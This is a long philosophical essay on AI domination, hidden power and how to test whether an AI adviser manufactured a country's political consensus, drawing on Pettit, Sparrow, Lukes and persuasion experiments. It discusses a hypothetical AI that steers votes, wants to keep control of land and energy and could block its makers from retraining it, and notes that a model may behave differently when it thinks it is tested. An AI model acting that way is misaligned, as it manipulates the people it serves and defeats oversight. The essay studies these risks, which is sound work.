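Blunt responds by imagining a different society. A legislator lays down the laws of apartheid and then dies. Automatons enforce the laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. The privileged group doesn't dominate the others, because it can't change the rules either. Neither do the automatons, which have no will, or the legislator, who no longer exists. But unlike the islanders, the excluded group still can't enter the parks or the universities. Blunt tentatively suggests that this may be "pure" systemic domination, with no dominator. He adds that the possibility is too remote to be pressing today.

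Blunt's suggestion doesn't fit his own definition, which requires an agent with the capacity to interfere. In systemic cases, he says, that agent is whoever shapes the rules, and here that person is dead. He could drop the requirement, but he would then have to explain why a badly designed set of laws dominates people and a mountain range doesn't. Alternatively, he could say that the excluded group suffers a grave injustice other than domination.

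The advised country's AI could outlive its makers, as the automatons do, if the company that trained it dissolved and nobody knew how to retrain it. But when a farmer argues with an automaton, it applies the same rule again, whereas the AI notices that she cares about her grandchildren and brings up flood defences. The AI therefore has a kind of discretion that the automatons lack, which makes it more like an official who decides each application as he pleases. Its makers gave it the goal, perhaps by accident, but human masters didn't choose what formed their characters either.

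### The company behind the adviser

The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Blunt's automatons alongside a present-day case from the economist Yanis Varoufakis. In some warehouses, algorithms have replaced human bosses. They assign the work, and when workers miss their targets, the algorithms cut their hours or fire them. The workers typically have no way to contest this. But here somebody can reprogram the machine. A warehouse owner who can rewrite the software has power over the workers, whether or not the software itself can dominate them.

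Several writers who have applied theories of power to AI attribute the power to its owners. Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated* warns of "epistemic domination" by a handful of private companies, which control "the infrastructure of cognition itself" with no democratic mandate and almost no accountability. Farrell and colleagues worry that concentrated ownership of large models will let the owners take the gains at other people's expense. Lukes also attributes the power to people, namely those who know how to use AI.

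In the advised country, who dominates people depends on whether the AI or the company could stop the other. If the company can retrain the AI or switch it off, the AI is like an overseer on an estate, who has power over the workers but whom the owner can dismiss. The overseer and the owner both dominate the workers. If the AI could prevent the company from retraining it, the company no longer dominates people, and the AI does so on its own account.

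The company may not know that its product wants to keep control of land and energy. On Pettit's view, it could still dominate people, because it needs to know only that it could change what the AI tells them. In the same way, a newspaper's owner could dominate a politician without reading the paper. But a company can also have this ability without knowing it. Suppose that the AI knows it can move votes but has no preference about who governs, while the company wants to influence the vote and doesn't know that it could. The AI meets Pettit's conditions even though it has no wish to use its power. The company has only a material power, and would begin to dominate the country once its directors learned that they could influence the vote.

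Parliament is a third possibility, because it put the AI in charge and could repeal the law. This fits the AI's official powers fairly well but fits its advice less well, since parliament never authorised the AI to change how people vote, and members of parliament have been taking the same advice as everyone else.

It matters which candidate is right because they call for different remedies. Competition law and outside audits can restrain a company, but they would restrain an AI only while someone could still carry out the auditors' recommendations.

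### Power that nobody holds

There might be no dominator to restrain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seeking power. Governments and businesses have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need weakens as AI takes over this work. Each firm or ministry automates because its rivals do, and the economy, the state and the culture slowly stop responding to what people want.

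A version of the advised country could come about without anyone planning it. Twenty firms sell competing advisers, none of which has a hidden goal. People prefer advisers that make life sound manageable, so the firms train their advisers to sound reassuring. After twenty years, hardly anyone thinks taking back land and energy policy is worth the trouble. Support stands at 2%, as in the original version, but nobody could have brought this about alone.

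These citizens have no master, so in Lovett's view they aren't dominated, though they may have suffered a great loss. Bales might call that loss disenfranchisement. Other theorists in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey say that structures can dominate. Nineteenth-century labour republicans pointed out that a man without land or tools had to find an employer. He might be free to refuse any particular one, but not all of them. Alex Gourevitch calls this "structural domination". The term would fit the twenty advisers if people could easily switch between them but couldn't hold a job or deal with a government office without one.

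The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who takes a similar view, thinks that whether a mugger dominates his victim depends on who they are. If the mugger has just escaped from slavery in the American South and his victim is an elderly slave-owner, the mugger could kill him on the spot, but the law and customs of the whole society favor the victim. For Gädeke, a capacity to interfere amounts to domination only when social norms give one party a higher standing than the other.

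Oddly, this implies that an AI the law treats as property might resemble the mugger more than the slave-owner, however dangerous it was, because it has no standing of its own. The AI in the advised country is different, because parliament gave it official authority and citizens treat its word as settling an argument. On Gädeke's account, their respect for the AI would be part of what makes its power dominating, whereas for Pettit it is irrelevant.

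It is somewhat dangerous to conclude too readily that domination is structural, because then nobody in particular has to answer for it. That would suit a company that knew what its adviser was doing. An investigator should rule out the AI and its owners before concluding that nobody in particular dominates the citizens.

### Sparrow's friendly master

Robert Sparrow has no doubt that AI would dominate people if it far surpassed them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made in 1970 about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much work on AI safety tries to ensure that such machines would be kind. Sparrow argues that kindness would not prevent domination, because people would still be in the position of pets.

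By Pettit's definition, a superintelligent AI would dominate people merely by being able to interfere with them as it pleased. Sparrow considers several reasons a friendly AI might not count as dominating them.

A superintelligent AI might interfere with people only when this was good for them, but Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might instead ask people what they wanted and carry it out, like a civil service that never makes policy. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", so that people who aren't convinced can stop it. People can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent AI could defeat any such attempt, which is why they want it to be friendly.

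Finally, Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that an AI would never want to harm anyone, it would still be able to harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that designers could impose such a limit or that a machine with hardwired desires would count as an agent. The limit could also permanently fix a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

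Pettit leaves slightly more room than Sparrow does for a powerful AI that does not dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pettit says that domination normally continues until something external removes the option of interfering, but he allows that an internal obstacle might also end it if it disabled the powerful party as a deep-seated neurosis would. An AI whose training had made interference unthinkable might therefore not dominate, while one that considered interfering and always decided against it would, even if the two behaved identically for decades.

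Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which he takes to show whether people feel dominated. He assumes that people tend to have an accurate sense of their relationships, and he expects them to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats do to their owners. The advised country is a problem for this part of his argument, because its citizens don't pander to their AI and would easily pass a test of whether they feel dominated. His main argument doesn't depend on how people sense their relationships, since it rests on what the AI is able to do.

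The argument applies to any adviser that could start lying with impunity, whether or not it is superintelligent. Sparrow assumes superintelligence for the sake of argument, and admits that he struggles to form an opinion on how likely it is.

### Luck's analogy with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts nearly all of this but asks whether it would be so bad. As he presents Sparrow's argument, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him: all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free and therefore perfectly good.

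Every reason Sparrow gives also applies to God. God could interfere in human choices at will, his goodness doesn't give people any control over him, they can't overthrow him, and they are not his equals. Luck finds a parallel to hardwired desires in theology, since a perfectly good being is unable to want anything immoral, yet believers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, has to reject a step in this argument.

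Luck rejects the first. He describes a future in which a friendly AI gives people marvellous technologies, and they grow decadent and so afraid of losing their luxuries that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. If the AI can never act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life, whereas an AI that can do so stops them. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as possible while still leaving room for someone to interfere for the right reasons. He compares this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, since removing the power altogether would also remove the care and intimacy that children need.

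Pettit has a reply to the story about the aliens. People who set out to conquer the galaxy are about to dominate everyone else in it, so a republican can want them stopped for the sake of freedom. That would justify a check on what humanity does to others, but not a power that could also decide how people live among themselves.

The analogy is weakest on trust. In Swinburne's account God is good by definition, but an AI is only as good as its training has made it, and the people under its power would have to find out how good that is. Luck himself says that developing a friendly superintelligence may well be very bad for other reasons, and that he is not particularly confident it would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. The AI in the advised country is not the right kind of agent, since it wants to keep control whether or not that is right.

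Luck's AI also interferes openly, so the would-be conquerors know that something has stopped them. An AI that had advised them for a few centuries might have talked them out of the war without their ever noticing a limit on their freedom. Many people would prefer the advising AI because nobody has to use force, but the conquerors in Luck's story can at least resent the AI and argue about whether it was right.

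Both philosophers agree that a superintelligence would dominate people, but they disagree about whether anyone should accept it. This disagreement became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

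Sparrow would oppose a handover however wise the AI was, even if people had agreed to it, because a man who sells himself into slavery still has a master. Luck's answer would depend on what the AI was like. Amodei's distinction is close to Sparrow's concession that AI can be a useful tool, but for a republican the size of the task matters less than whether people can take it back. An AI could run a country's entire power grid without dominating anyone if voters were really able to dismiss it, while a self-driving car would dominate its passenger if he couldn't make it stop.

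Keeping AI subject to democratic processes is closer to what republicans ask for. The advised country has done that, with its elected parliament and scheduled vote. Humans are in charge there by every formal measure, but for twenty years the AI has told them what to consider before they decide.

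## Whether hidden power can be tested

The claim that the AI produced the advised country's agreement is causal, so some possible observation should count against it. If none could, the claim is unfalsifiable, and the 98% who are content have no reason to take it seriously.

### The charge

Nelson Polsby made this charge in 1963, in a passage that Lukes quotes. He was criticising researchers who held that each social class has objective interests, whatever its members think. Suppose such a researcher expects workers to oppose their employers and finds that they agree instead. If the researcher can dismiss the finding by saying that the workers have misunderstood their own interests, no behaviour could disprove the theory. Polsby says its statements would be "metaphysical rather than empirical". He preferred to go by what people did, counting disagreement within a class as a conflict of interests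 and agreement between classes as harmony.

The problem is worse in the advised country. If citizens object to the AI, a critic can cite their objections as evidence of domination. If they don't object, the critic can cite their silence as evidence that the domination is complete. If they say they have thought it over, the critic can reply that people whose wants the AI had shaped would say that too. This critic would reach the same verdict about any country with an AI adviser, even one where the AI had given only honest and balanced advice.

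Polsby also doubted that anyone could study things that don't happen. For every event, infinitely many alternatives fail to occur, so a researcher needs some reason to pick out a few of them. He accepted studying outcomes that a significant number of local people wanted and didn't get, but not outcomes that only an outside observer thought important. Raymond Wolfinger, another critic of Bachrach and Baratz, saw no way to tell whether power had kept people from making a demand or the theory predicting that demand was wrong. For example, if a theory of rational behaviour predicts that people left to themselves would demand clean air, and they don't demand it, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong about people.

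Bachrach and Baratz disagreed with the pluralists about much else, but they conceded this point. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, they wrote that if there appears to be "universal acquiescence in the status quo", nobody can determine empirically whether the consensus is genuine or enforced. They suggested leaving the problem to a philosopher. Lukes notes that they seem unsure whether this kind of power requires an observable conflict, or can exist without one but never be detected. On the first reading, the AI has not exercised this kind of power over the advised country, while on the second it may have done so without leaving any evidence. In an encyclopedia article, Lukes (2012) says this impasse led to the three-dimensional view.

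### A counterfactual and a mechanism

In reply to the charge, Lukes says that identifying real interests, meaning what people would choose if they were free of the power in question, always rests on "empirically supportable and refutable hypotheses". He thinks Polsby and Wolfinger concluded that hidden power was absent because it was hard to detect. He is right that a researcher's inability to show that power was at work in some town doesn't prove there was none, though it doesn't prove there was some either.

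So he also describes the evidence a researcher would need. Anyone who says that A exercised power over B implies a counterfactual, that B would otherwise have thought, wanted or done something else. Dahl could infer the alternative from open disagreements, but where there is no conflict, the researcher needs indirect grounds for expecting B to have thought differently. The researcher must also identify the mechanism by which A prevented this.

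A claim of hidden power can therefore fail in more than one way. People who escape A's influence may still think what they thought before, or A may have had no means of influencing them. Lukes adds that A must have been able to act differently and to find out how its actions affected people. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have checked. He doesn't think cigarette companies exercised this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An AI that could not have discovered its effect on votes would be like those early cigarette companies, and showing this would refute the claim that it exercised hidden power.

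Power can also be hard to detect when more than one cause is enough to produce the same result. Lukes imagines two agents who act at the same time, each doing enough to change B's mind. Neither makes a difference to the result, because the other would have produced it alone. He says that both exercise power in an "operative" sense but not in an "effective" one, which requires a difference to the result. The same could happen if the advised country's largest newspapers dwelt on the failures of the old ministries just as the AI does. If investigators silenced the AI for a year, opinion might not move, because readers would still get the same selection of facts from the papers. The investigators would then wrongly clear the AI unless they also looked at places where people read something else.

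This possibility could easily become an excuse, because whenever a test finds nothing, someone can suppose that another influence was maintaining the consensus. Dahl had complained of the same habit in people who believed in a hidden ruling elite. The excuse is legitimate if the person offering it names the other influence and somebody can then test what happens without it.

### Bradshaw's objection

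Alan Bradshaw's complaint about an absurdly asocial world, published in *Sociology* in 1976, applies to the question of what B would want without A. To answer it, a researcher has to imagine A gone. But B also has parents, an employer, a church and a favourite newspaper, any of which may have shaped what B wants. If the researcher leaves them in, B's new preference may be theirs rather than B's own. Removing them too would leave hardly anything of the person who was supposed to choose.

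Lukes, who replied in the same volume, had proposed a less demanding test, which requires only independence from A's power. A researcher studying a steel company's power over a town has to ask what the townspeople would want without the company's influence, but doesn't have to exclude the influence of their parents and churches.

This only partly answers the objection, because the narrower test establishes less. If people demand clean air once the company has gone, the company was probably holding the demand back. That doesn't show that they really want clean air in some deeper sense, since a newspaper campaign might have given them the idea. A researcher can therefore show that a particular agent shaped a consensus without first proving what people's real interests are. This would be worth knowing in the advised country, because many citizens would want to hear that their opinions depended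 on the AI's advice, whatever they decided to do about it.

In a note, Lukes quotes a different test from the political theorist William Connolly. One policy is more in a person's interest than another if that person would choose its results after experiencing both. This test doesn't require anyone to imagine a world without parents or churches. The citizens of the advised country could live under elected ministries for five years and then compare them with the AI. They would need an account of both periods from somebody other than the AI, and they might well disagree about whether five years was enough.

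### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to meet both of Lukes's requirements in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes holds up as a model. Crenson asked why many American cities had not made an issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population fully explained the differences between cities. He then compared the neighbouring Indiana cities of Gary and East Chicago, which had similar populations and were equally polluted. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary did not act until 1962.

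Crenson's explanation was that US Steel had built and dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago had none when it passed its law. US Steel seldom intervened in the debate. For years its reputation alone kept people from raising the subject, because they expected the company to object. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and then do nothing either way. He thought a fight might have accomplished something. When Gary finally acted, largely because the state or federal government might otherwise step in, US Steel influenced the content of the law without taking any action on it.

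Lukes argues that a company's inaction, though it may seem an odd thing to call a cause, can have definite consequences if the researcher can say what would have happened had the company acted. For example, if US Steel had openly opposed pollution controls, the campaigners would have had the fight they wanted.

Crenson then tested his explanation with interviews of political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party could use it to gain influence with industry. Cities preoccupied with business development tended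 to ignore air pollution.

Crenson's study could have counted against his theory. If East Chicago had also waited until 1962, the comparison would have given no reason to blame US Steel. If leaders in the 51 cities had reported as much concern about pollution where industry was powerful as where it was weak, Crenson would have had to give up his general explanation. Neither happened. Lukes says the evidence does not contradict Crenson's hypotheses but supports them only weakly. He admits in a note that the highest correlation was 0.61 and that most were between 0.20 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.3 means one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

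Other explanations haven't been ruled out. Gary and East Chicago differed in their companies and their parties, and a comparison of two cities can't show how much each difference mattered. Kenneth Newton, another political scientist, suggested that some forms of city government are bad at handling air pollution. The most serious rival explanation is that people feared losing their jobs. Lukes finds it more than plausible that informed citizens would choose not to be poisoned, but only assuming that cleaner air wouldn't put them out of work. That is a large assumption in a town that one company had built. A steelworker in Gary might have hated the smoke but kept quiet to protect his job. US Steel would then have had power over what he said without having changed what he wanted.

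For this reason the study is better evidence that power can work without open conflict than that it can shape wants. Lukes places it on the border between his second and third dimensions. Crenson did argue that local institutions can influence "what people choose to care about", but his comparison doesn't depend on that claim. He could also assume that people have an interest in not being poisoned, which hardly anyone disputes. It is much more contentious to say that people in the advised country have an interest in running the power stations themselves, since the stations may already run well.

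### A century in an Appalachian valley

A commenter on *Lukes on power* answered Daniel Little's complaint about missing mechanisms by pointing to John Gaventa's work. Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is a study of a poor coal-mining valley in central Appalachia, where an absentee, British-owned company held most of the land. Gaventa wanted to know why people with so much to complain about had so rarely protested. Lukes calls the book a fine example of the analysis he had in mind.

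Crenson compared cities, while Gaventa followed one valley from the company's arrival in the late nineteenth century to the 1970s. He argued that people in the valley had stopped protesting because they lost early conflicts with those who controlled the land and the jobs, and after repeated defeats came to expect nothing else. In time they took their powerlessness for granted, and those in control no longer needed to defeat them. When the balance of power shifted, some residents began to protest again.

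The order of events matters because many outsiders put the quiet down to a fatalistic mountain culture. If people had been just as passive before the company came, or had stayed passive whenever its hold weakened, the cultural explanation would have looked better than Gaventa's. A lasting culture of fatalism doesn't easily explain why protest grew when the company's power weakened and faded when it recovered.

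But fear could produce the same pattern. A miner who might lose his house for complaining has good reason to keep quiet until the danger has passed, even if he has resented the company all along. To show that power had also changed people's beliefs, a researcher would need to know what they told each other when they felt safe. Outside organisers complicate the question further, since they may help people express an old grievance or persuade them to adopt a new one. These possibilities are hard to separate by studying a single valley, although the long record at least shows the order of events.

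### When people get a way out

Lukes takes another kind of test from Gramsci, who noticed that people may profess one view of the world and act on another. Gramsci thought that in normal times a subordinate group follows ideas borrowed from its rulers, and its own outlook appears only in flashes. Lukes doesn't assume that a social group has an outlook of its own, but he thinks researchers can learn a lot from watching what people do when the apparatus of power weakens or disappears. Gramsci's example was the Catholic Church, which suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution broke its regular contact with believers. Lukes adds the Czechs' reaction when their communist government loosened its controls in 1968.

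Such moments are rare, so Lukes also suggests watching how people in ordinary times respond to a chance to leave a subordinate position. He applies this to the Indian caste system, which could plausibly rest on a genuine consensus about values that outsiders reject. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that a low caste could sometimes rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, a process he called "Sanskritization". Lukes acknowledges the objection that people who climb a hierarchy seem to accept it. He answers that the system officially forbade the climb and treated caste as hereditary and unchangeable, so the climbers' behaviour didn't match the beliefs they were supposed to hold. Their behaviour is good evidence that they did not accept their own place, though it is only weak evidence that they rejected caste itself.

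The mass conversions are stronger evidence. Many of the people whom caste society called Untouchables, and who now often call themselves Dalits, left Hinduism for Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, all of which preached equality. In the best-known case, B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism in 1956. Twenty years earlier he had said that a religion did not deserve the name if it refused to recognise its followers as human beings, give them water or let them into its temples. Lukes concludes that power led the lower castes to accept their status.

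If an egalitarian religion had instead been open to these people for generations, and hardly anyone had joined even though they could do so without risk or sacrifice, that would have been evidence of a genuine consensus. So the people who stayed are as relevant as the people who left, but Lukes doesn't report what share of those who could have converted did. He had criticised Dahl for a similar omission, because Dahl studied only the groups that had entered New Haven's politics and concluded that any dissatisfied group could enter.

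The conversions also have several possible explanations. The converts may have accepted their status until a new religion gave them another way to see it, as Lukes's argument requires. They may never have accepted it and only been waiting for a way out, as James Scott would expect, in which case caste society had controlled their behaviour but not their wants. Or the preachers may have created a new desire for equality. Some people may have converted for practical advantages. Lukes notes that Christians and Muslims in India kept caste distinctions among themselves, so a change of religion didn't always bring a change of outlook. Songs, petitions and private letters from before the preachers arrived might show whether people already resented their position, which could help to decide between these explanations.

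Lukes accepts that evidence of this kind will never be conclusive, but it can still make one explanation more likely. In the advised country, it seems at first to suggest that the consensus is genuine. The citizens can vote to take back control, and 98% of them decline to do so. If mass conversion is evidence against a genuine consensus, then so few people taking an available exit should be evidence for one.

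Lukes does say that people must perceive the opportunity. This condition is sensible, but a critic could abuse it by concluding that anyone who doesn't take the opportunity must have failed to perceive it. An investigator can avoid this by checking separately what people know. In the advised country, people know about the vote and understand what it would do, so they perceive the opportunity. The critic's better reply is that the AI keeps advising them until polling day. Ambedkar's followers had a leader who openly attacked the old beliefs, and the Czechs had newspapers that were suddenly free to print what they liked. A comparable test of the advised country would have to interrupt the AI's advice.

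### What the result of a test is worth

Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI manufactured the consensus and a 50% chance that people would have come to it anyway. The numbers that follow are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real ones.

The first piece of evidence is the near-unanimity itself. If a 98% majority is equally likely whether or not the AI manufactured the agreement, learning about the majority leaves the probability of manufacture at 50%. This is Bachrach and Baratz's point about universal acquiescence, expressed as a probability, and it depends on the assumption that the two likelihoods are equal. If studies of many countries found that manufactured agreement reached 98% twice as often as free agreement did, the same poll would raise the probability of manufacture to 67%.

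Suppose the AI stops discussing land and energy for two years, while everything else goes on as before. The investigator decides in advance what counts as a marked fall in support for the AI's control, perhaps from 98% to below 80%. The investigator puts the chance of such a fall at 0.6 if the AI manufactured the consensus, and no higher because some opinions outlast their cause. If people would have agreed anyway, the chance is 0.1, since a drought or a scandal might turn them against the AI for unrelated reasons.

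Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of manufacture. If support falls, it is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

If support holds, it is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%.

A fall in support would therefore be strong evidence against the AI, while steady support would be moderate evidence in its favour. The remaining 31% is too high to ignore, but a second test could reduce it further.

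Before the test, the investigator expects a fall with probability 0.35 and no fall with probability 0.65. Weighted by these probabilities, the two possible later estimates average exactly 50%, the investigator's starting estimate. The same is true of any test, so if one result would make somebody more suspicious, the opposite result has to make them less suspicious. Polsby's opponents broke this rule if they took workers' protests as a sign of class conflict and workers' contentment as a sign of false consciousness.

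The test is informative only to the extent that the chance of a marked fall in support differs depending on whether the AI manufactured that support. People may become anxious when a familiar adviser goes silent, and blame it for leaving them. If that made a marked fall 40% likely even when the AI hadn't manufactured their support, a fall would raise the probability that it had only to 60%, and steady support would lower it only to 40%. An investigator could make the two chances differ more by replacing the AI with a neutral adviser, so that nobody is left without help.

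### The shaping was too deep to fade

Suppose the two years pass and support stays at 98%. A critic who was sure the AI had manufactured this support now says that the AI shaped people too deeply for the effect to fade. This might be true, since people often keep their childhood beliefs long after leaving home, and some citizens have listened to the AI since they learned to read.

The calculation can include this possibility if the critic raises it before the test. Suppose one third of the initial probability of manufacture is assigned to deep shaping, which is no more likely than genuine agreement to lead to a fall. The rest is assigned to shallow shaping, which has an 85% chance of producing a fall. Together these still give the overall figure of 0.6. The table shows what happens when support holds.

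| Possibility | Probability before the test | Chance that support holds | Probability after support holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would have agreed anyway | 50% | 90% | 69% |
| The AI's shaping was shallow | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| The AI's shaping was deep | 17% | 90% | 23% |

The probability of deep shaping rose from 17% to 23%, but only because the test made shallow shaping much less likely. A critic can't count the rise as evidence for deep shaping over genuine agreement, which is still three times as probable, as it was before the test. The test couldn't distinguish between the two because the critic defined deep shaping to look just like genuine agreement.

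The critic's mistake is to narrow the meaning of "manufactured" after seeing the result. Before the test, the word included shaping that would fade, so a fall in support would have counted heavily against the AI. Once support has held, the critic keeps only the deep kind of shaping and gives it the full 50% that both kinds had shared. If the critic had meant only deep shaping from the start, a fall would have been no more likely under manufacture than under genuine agreement. The test could not have counted against the critic's claim, but it could not have supported it either, and a fall would have left the probability at 50% instead of raising it to 86%.

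A critic who believes in deep shaping can make the claim testable by predicting where else it should appear. If deep shaping comes from growing up with the AI, citizens who were already adults when the AI arrived should change their minds sooner than their children do. If it builds up with use, people who rarely consulted the AI should be easier to move than people who talked to it every day. If these predictions failed, the critic would have to consider deep shaping less likely. A critic who rejects every such prediction in advance makes the claim untestable, as Polsby charged.

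The AI's defenders can also explain away a result that goes against them. If support fell to 40% during the two years, they might say that people had merely panicked without their adviser and would soon recover their judgement. They would then need to make a prediction too, for instance that support would return to 98% within another year even if the AI stayed silent.

### When nobody is outside the influence

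Crenson's argument depended on comparing Gary with East Chicago, where US Steel did not dominate. Without that comparison, he could have described Gary's silence but would have had much less reason to blame the company for it. John Stuart Mill had no such comparison. In a passage that Lukes quotes from *The Subjection of Women*, Mill says that people might have learned something definite about the natural differences between the sexes if there had ever been a society in which men did not control women. He knew of none, so he thought nobody could say what women would be like without that control.

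If a single AI advised every country in the world, investigators would be in Mill's position. They could compare the present with the years before the AI, but prices, technology and a whole generation of voters would also have changed. They could compare heavy users with light ones, but people who avoid an adviser that everyone else relies on are probably unusual in other ways. Switching the AI off might not settle much, because by then it might be running hospitals and power stations, and any change in support for it might be due to the blackouts. The investigators would also have learned about the world from the AI, so it could have influenced their initial estimates of how likely support was to fall.

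The claim that the AI manufactured people's opinions could still be true. It would be false if people would have come to the same opinions without the AI, and a good comparison could give strong evidence of that. If support for taking back control also fell from 60% to 2% in provinces that had never used the AI, over the same years and after the same experience of its policies, most investigators would conclude that its advice had made little difference.

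If the influence is worldwide, the claim can't be tested in practice. Investigators can describe evidence that would help test it, such as a similar society that nobody had advised, but they can't get it. Such evidence may become available later. After Mill's death, many countries opened universities, professions and elections to women, which gave researchers some of the comparisons he had lacked. New evidence about a universal adviser could also turn up, perhaps in old records of how it chose what to mention.

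A claim is untestable in principle if even an ideal investigator, able to experiment on a thousand copies of the world, could find no evidence against it. A critic who answers every result by saying that the shaping went deeper is making such a claim. But the claim that an AI has influenced people's opinions worldwide can still be tested in principle. An investigator with a second copy of the world, in which the AI had never existed, could fairly easily see whether people there had come to the same opinions.

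In the 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes writes that the third dimension of power can't be observed directly and is "especially challenging" for social scientists who want evidence of it. His 1974 essay ends with a joke by the political scientist Frederick Frey, who mocked colleagues for working a little harder to make difficult things seem impossible. The criticism is fair to anyone who gave up on Gary, since Crenson found a way to study it, but less fair to an investigator who has no group of people the AI hasn't advised to study and can't safely switch the AI off. If this investigator began at 50% and has learned nothing since that favours either explanation, the estimate should still be 50%. Somebody may be able to check why the evidence is missing. If the AI drove rival advisers out of business or persuaded governments to stop collecting independent polls, that would be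 a fact about its power, but it wouldn't show what people would otherwise have wanted.

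## Measuring an AI's influence on what people want

Investigators can copy an AI, ask a copy that has no stake in land or energy a citizen's old question about the power stations, and compare its answer with the one the citizen received. Crenson could not make this kind of comparison in Gary, because he could not rerun the town's history with a different steel company.

Investigators of the advised country might also have logs of what the AI told each citizen about the old ministries, and in what order. They might have training records that show which behaviour its makers rewarded. They can also assign volunteers at random to different advisers and see whose opinions change. Only an experiment like this measures an effect on people, because the citizens could have ignored the AI even if the logs proved that it slanted every answer for twenty years.

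A copy may behave differently from the original if it concludes it is being tested, and Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. The logs would also contain the private conversations of a whole country. No team could read them all, so another AI would have to read most of them, and that AI should not be a copy of the one under investigation.

### Experiments with volunteers

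Ten minutes with a chatbot can change which values people put first, even if nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed text based on the same three models. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Even so, the people who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, relative to their relations with others, than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. People's opinions of their chatbot did not predict how far they had shifted.

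The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot with secret instructions then tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. When it argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to about 7.0 and stayed there. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations with another chatbot, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

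A weakness of this design is that the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem.

The experiments show that asking people whether they felt influenced is a poor way to tell whether they were. They don't show that deliberate influence lasts while accidental influence fades, because they measured different things.

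### Oberman's model of growing reliance

No experiment has followed people for twenty years, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a long relationship with an AI assistant mathematically. Its example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and after a year she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

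The model calls the share of her behaviour that follows the advice e. It changes from one round to the next by the rule

e(t+1) = (1 − d)e(t) + n(1 − e(t)).

Here d is the fraction of her reliance that fades each round, and n is the fraction of her remaining independence that a reliance-building message removes. Suppose n is 0.1, d is 0.05, and she starts with no reliance. After one round e is 0.1, after two it is 0.185, and after ten it is about 0.54. Growth slows because she has less independence left to lose, and e levels off at two thirds, where each message adds as much reliance as fades.

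Some evidence suggests that regular use affects whom people turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and reported whether they would choose an AI or a human in various situations. Their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen AI support. These are stated preferences, though, and Oberman's e is about what people do.

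Oberman then defines a person's power as what she can guarantee for herself. She picks the best plan she can without using the advice, and the adviser sends whatever messages would harm her most. In symbols, her guarantee is

W = max over her plans of (min over the adviser's messages of V),

where V is how well things go by her own standards. Suppose that each day she can do a hard task she values, worth 1, or an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always do the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy one, she does it on a fraction e of days, so she can guarantee herself only 1 − e. After ten rounds that is 0.46.

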